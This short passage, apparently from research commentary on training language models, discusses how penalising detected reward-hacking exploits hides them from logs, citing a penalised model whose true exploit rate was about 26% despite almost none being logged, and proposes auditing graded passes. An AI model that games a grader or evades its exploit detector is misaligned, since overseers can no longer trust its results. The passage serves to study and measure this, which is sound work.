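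Setting the reward to zero penalises the exploits that the grader recognises, which makes the logged figure harder to interpret. A similar log for Ward and colleagues' penalised model would have shown almost no exploits, although the true rate was about 26%. Xiaomi's grader examines attempts much more thoroughly than the simple detector used with that model, and the cleaned-up tasks left fewer loopholes, so Xiaomi's true rate may well be low. Checking a random sample of the attempts that the grader passed could provide an estimate.
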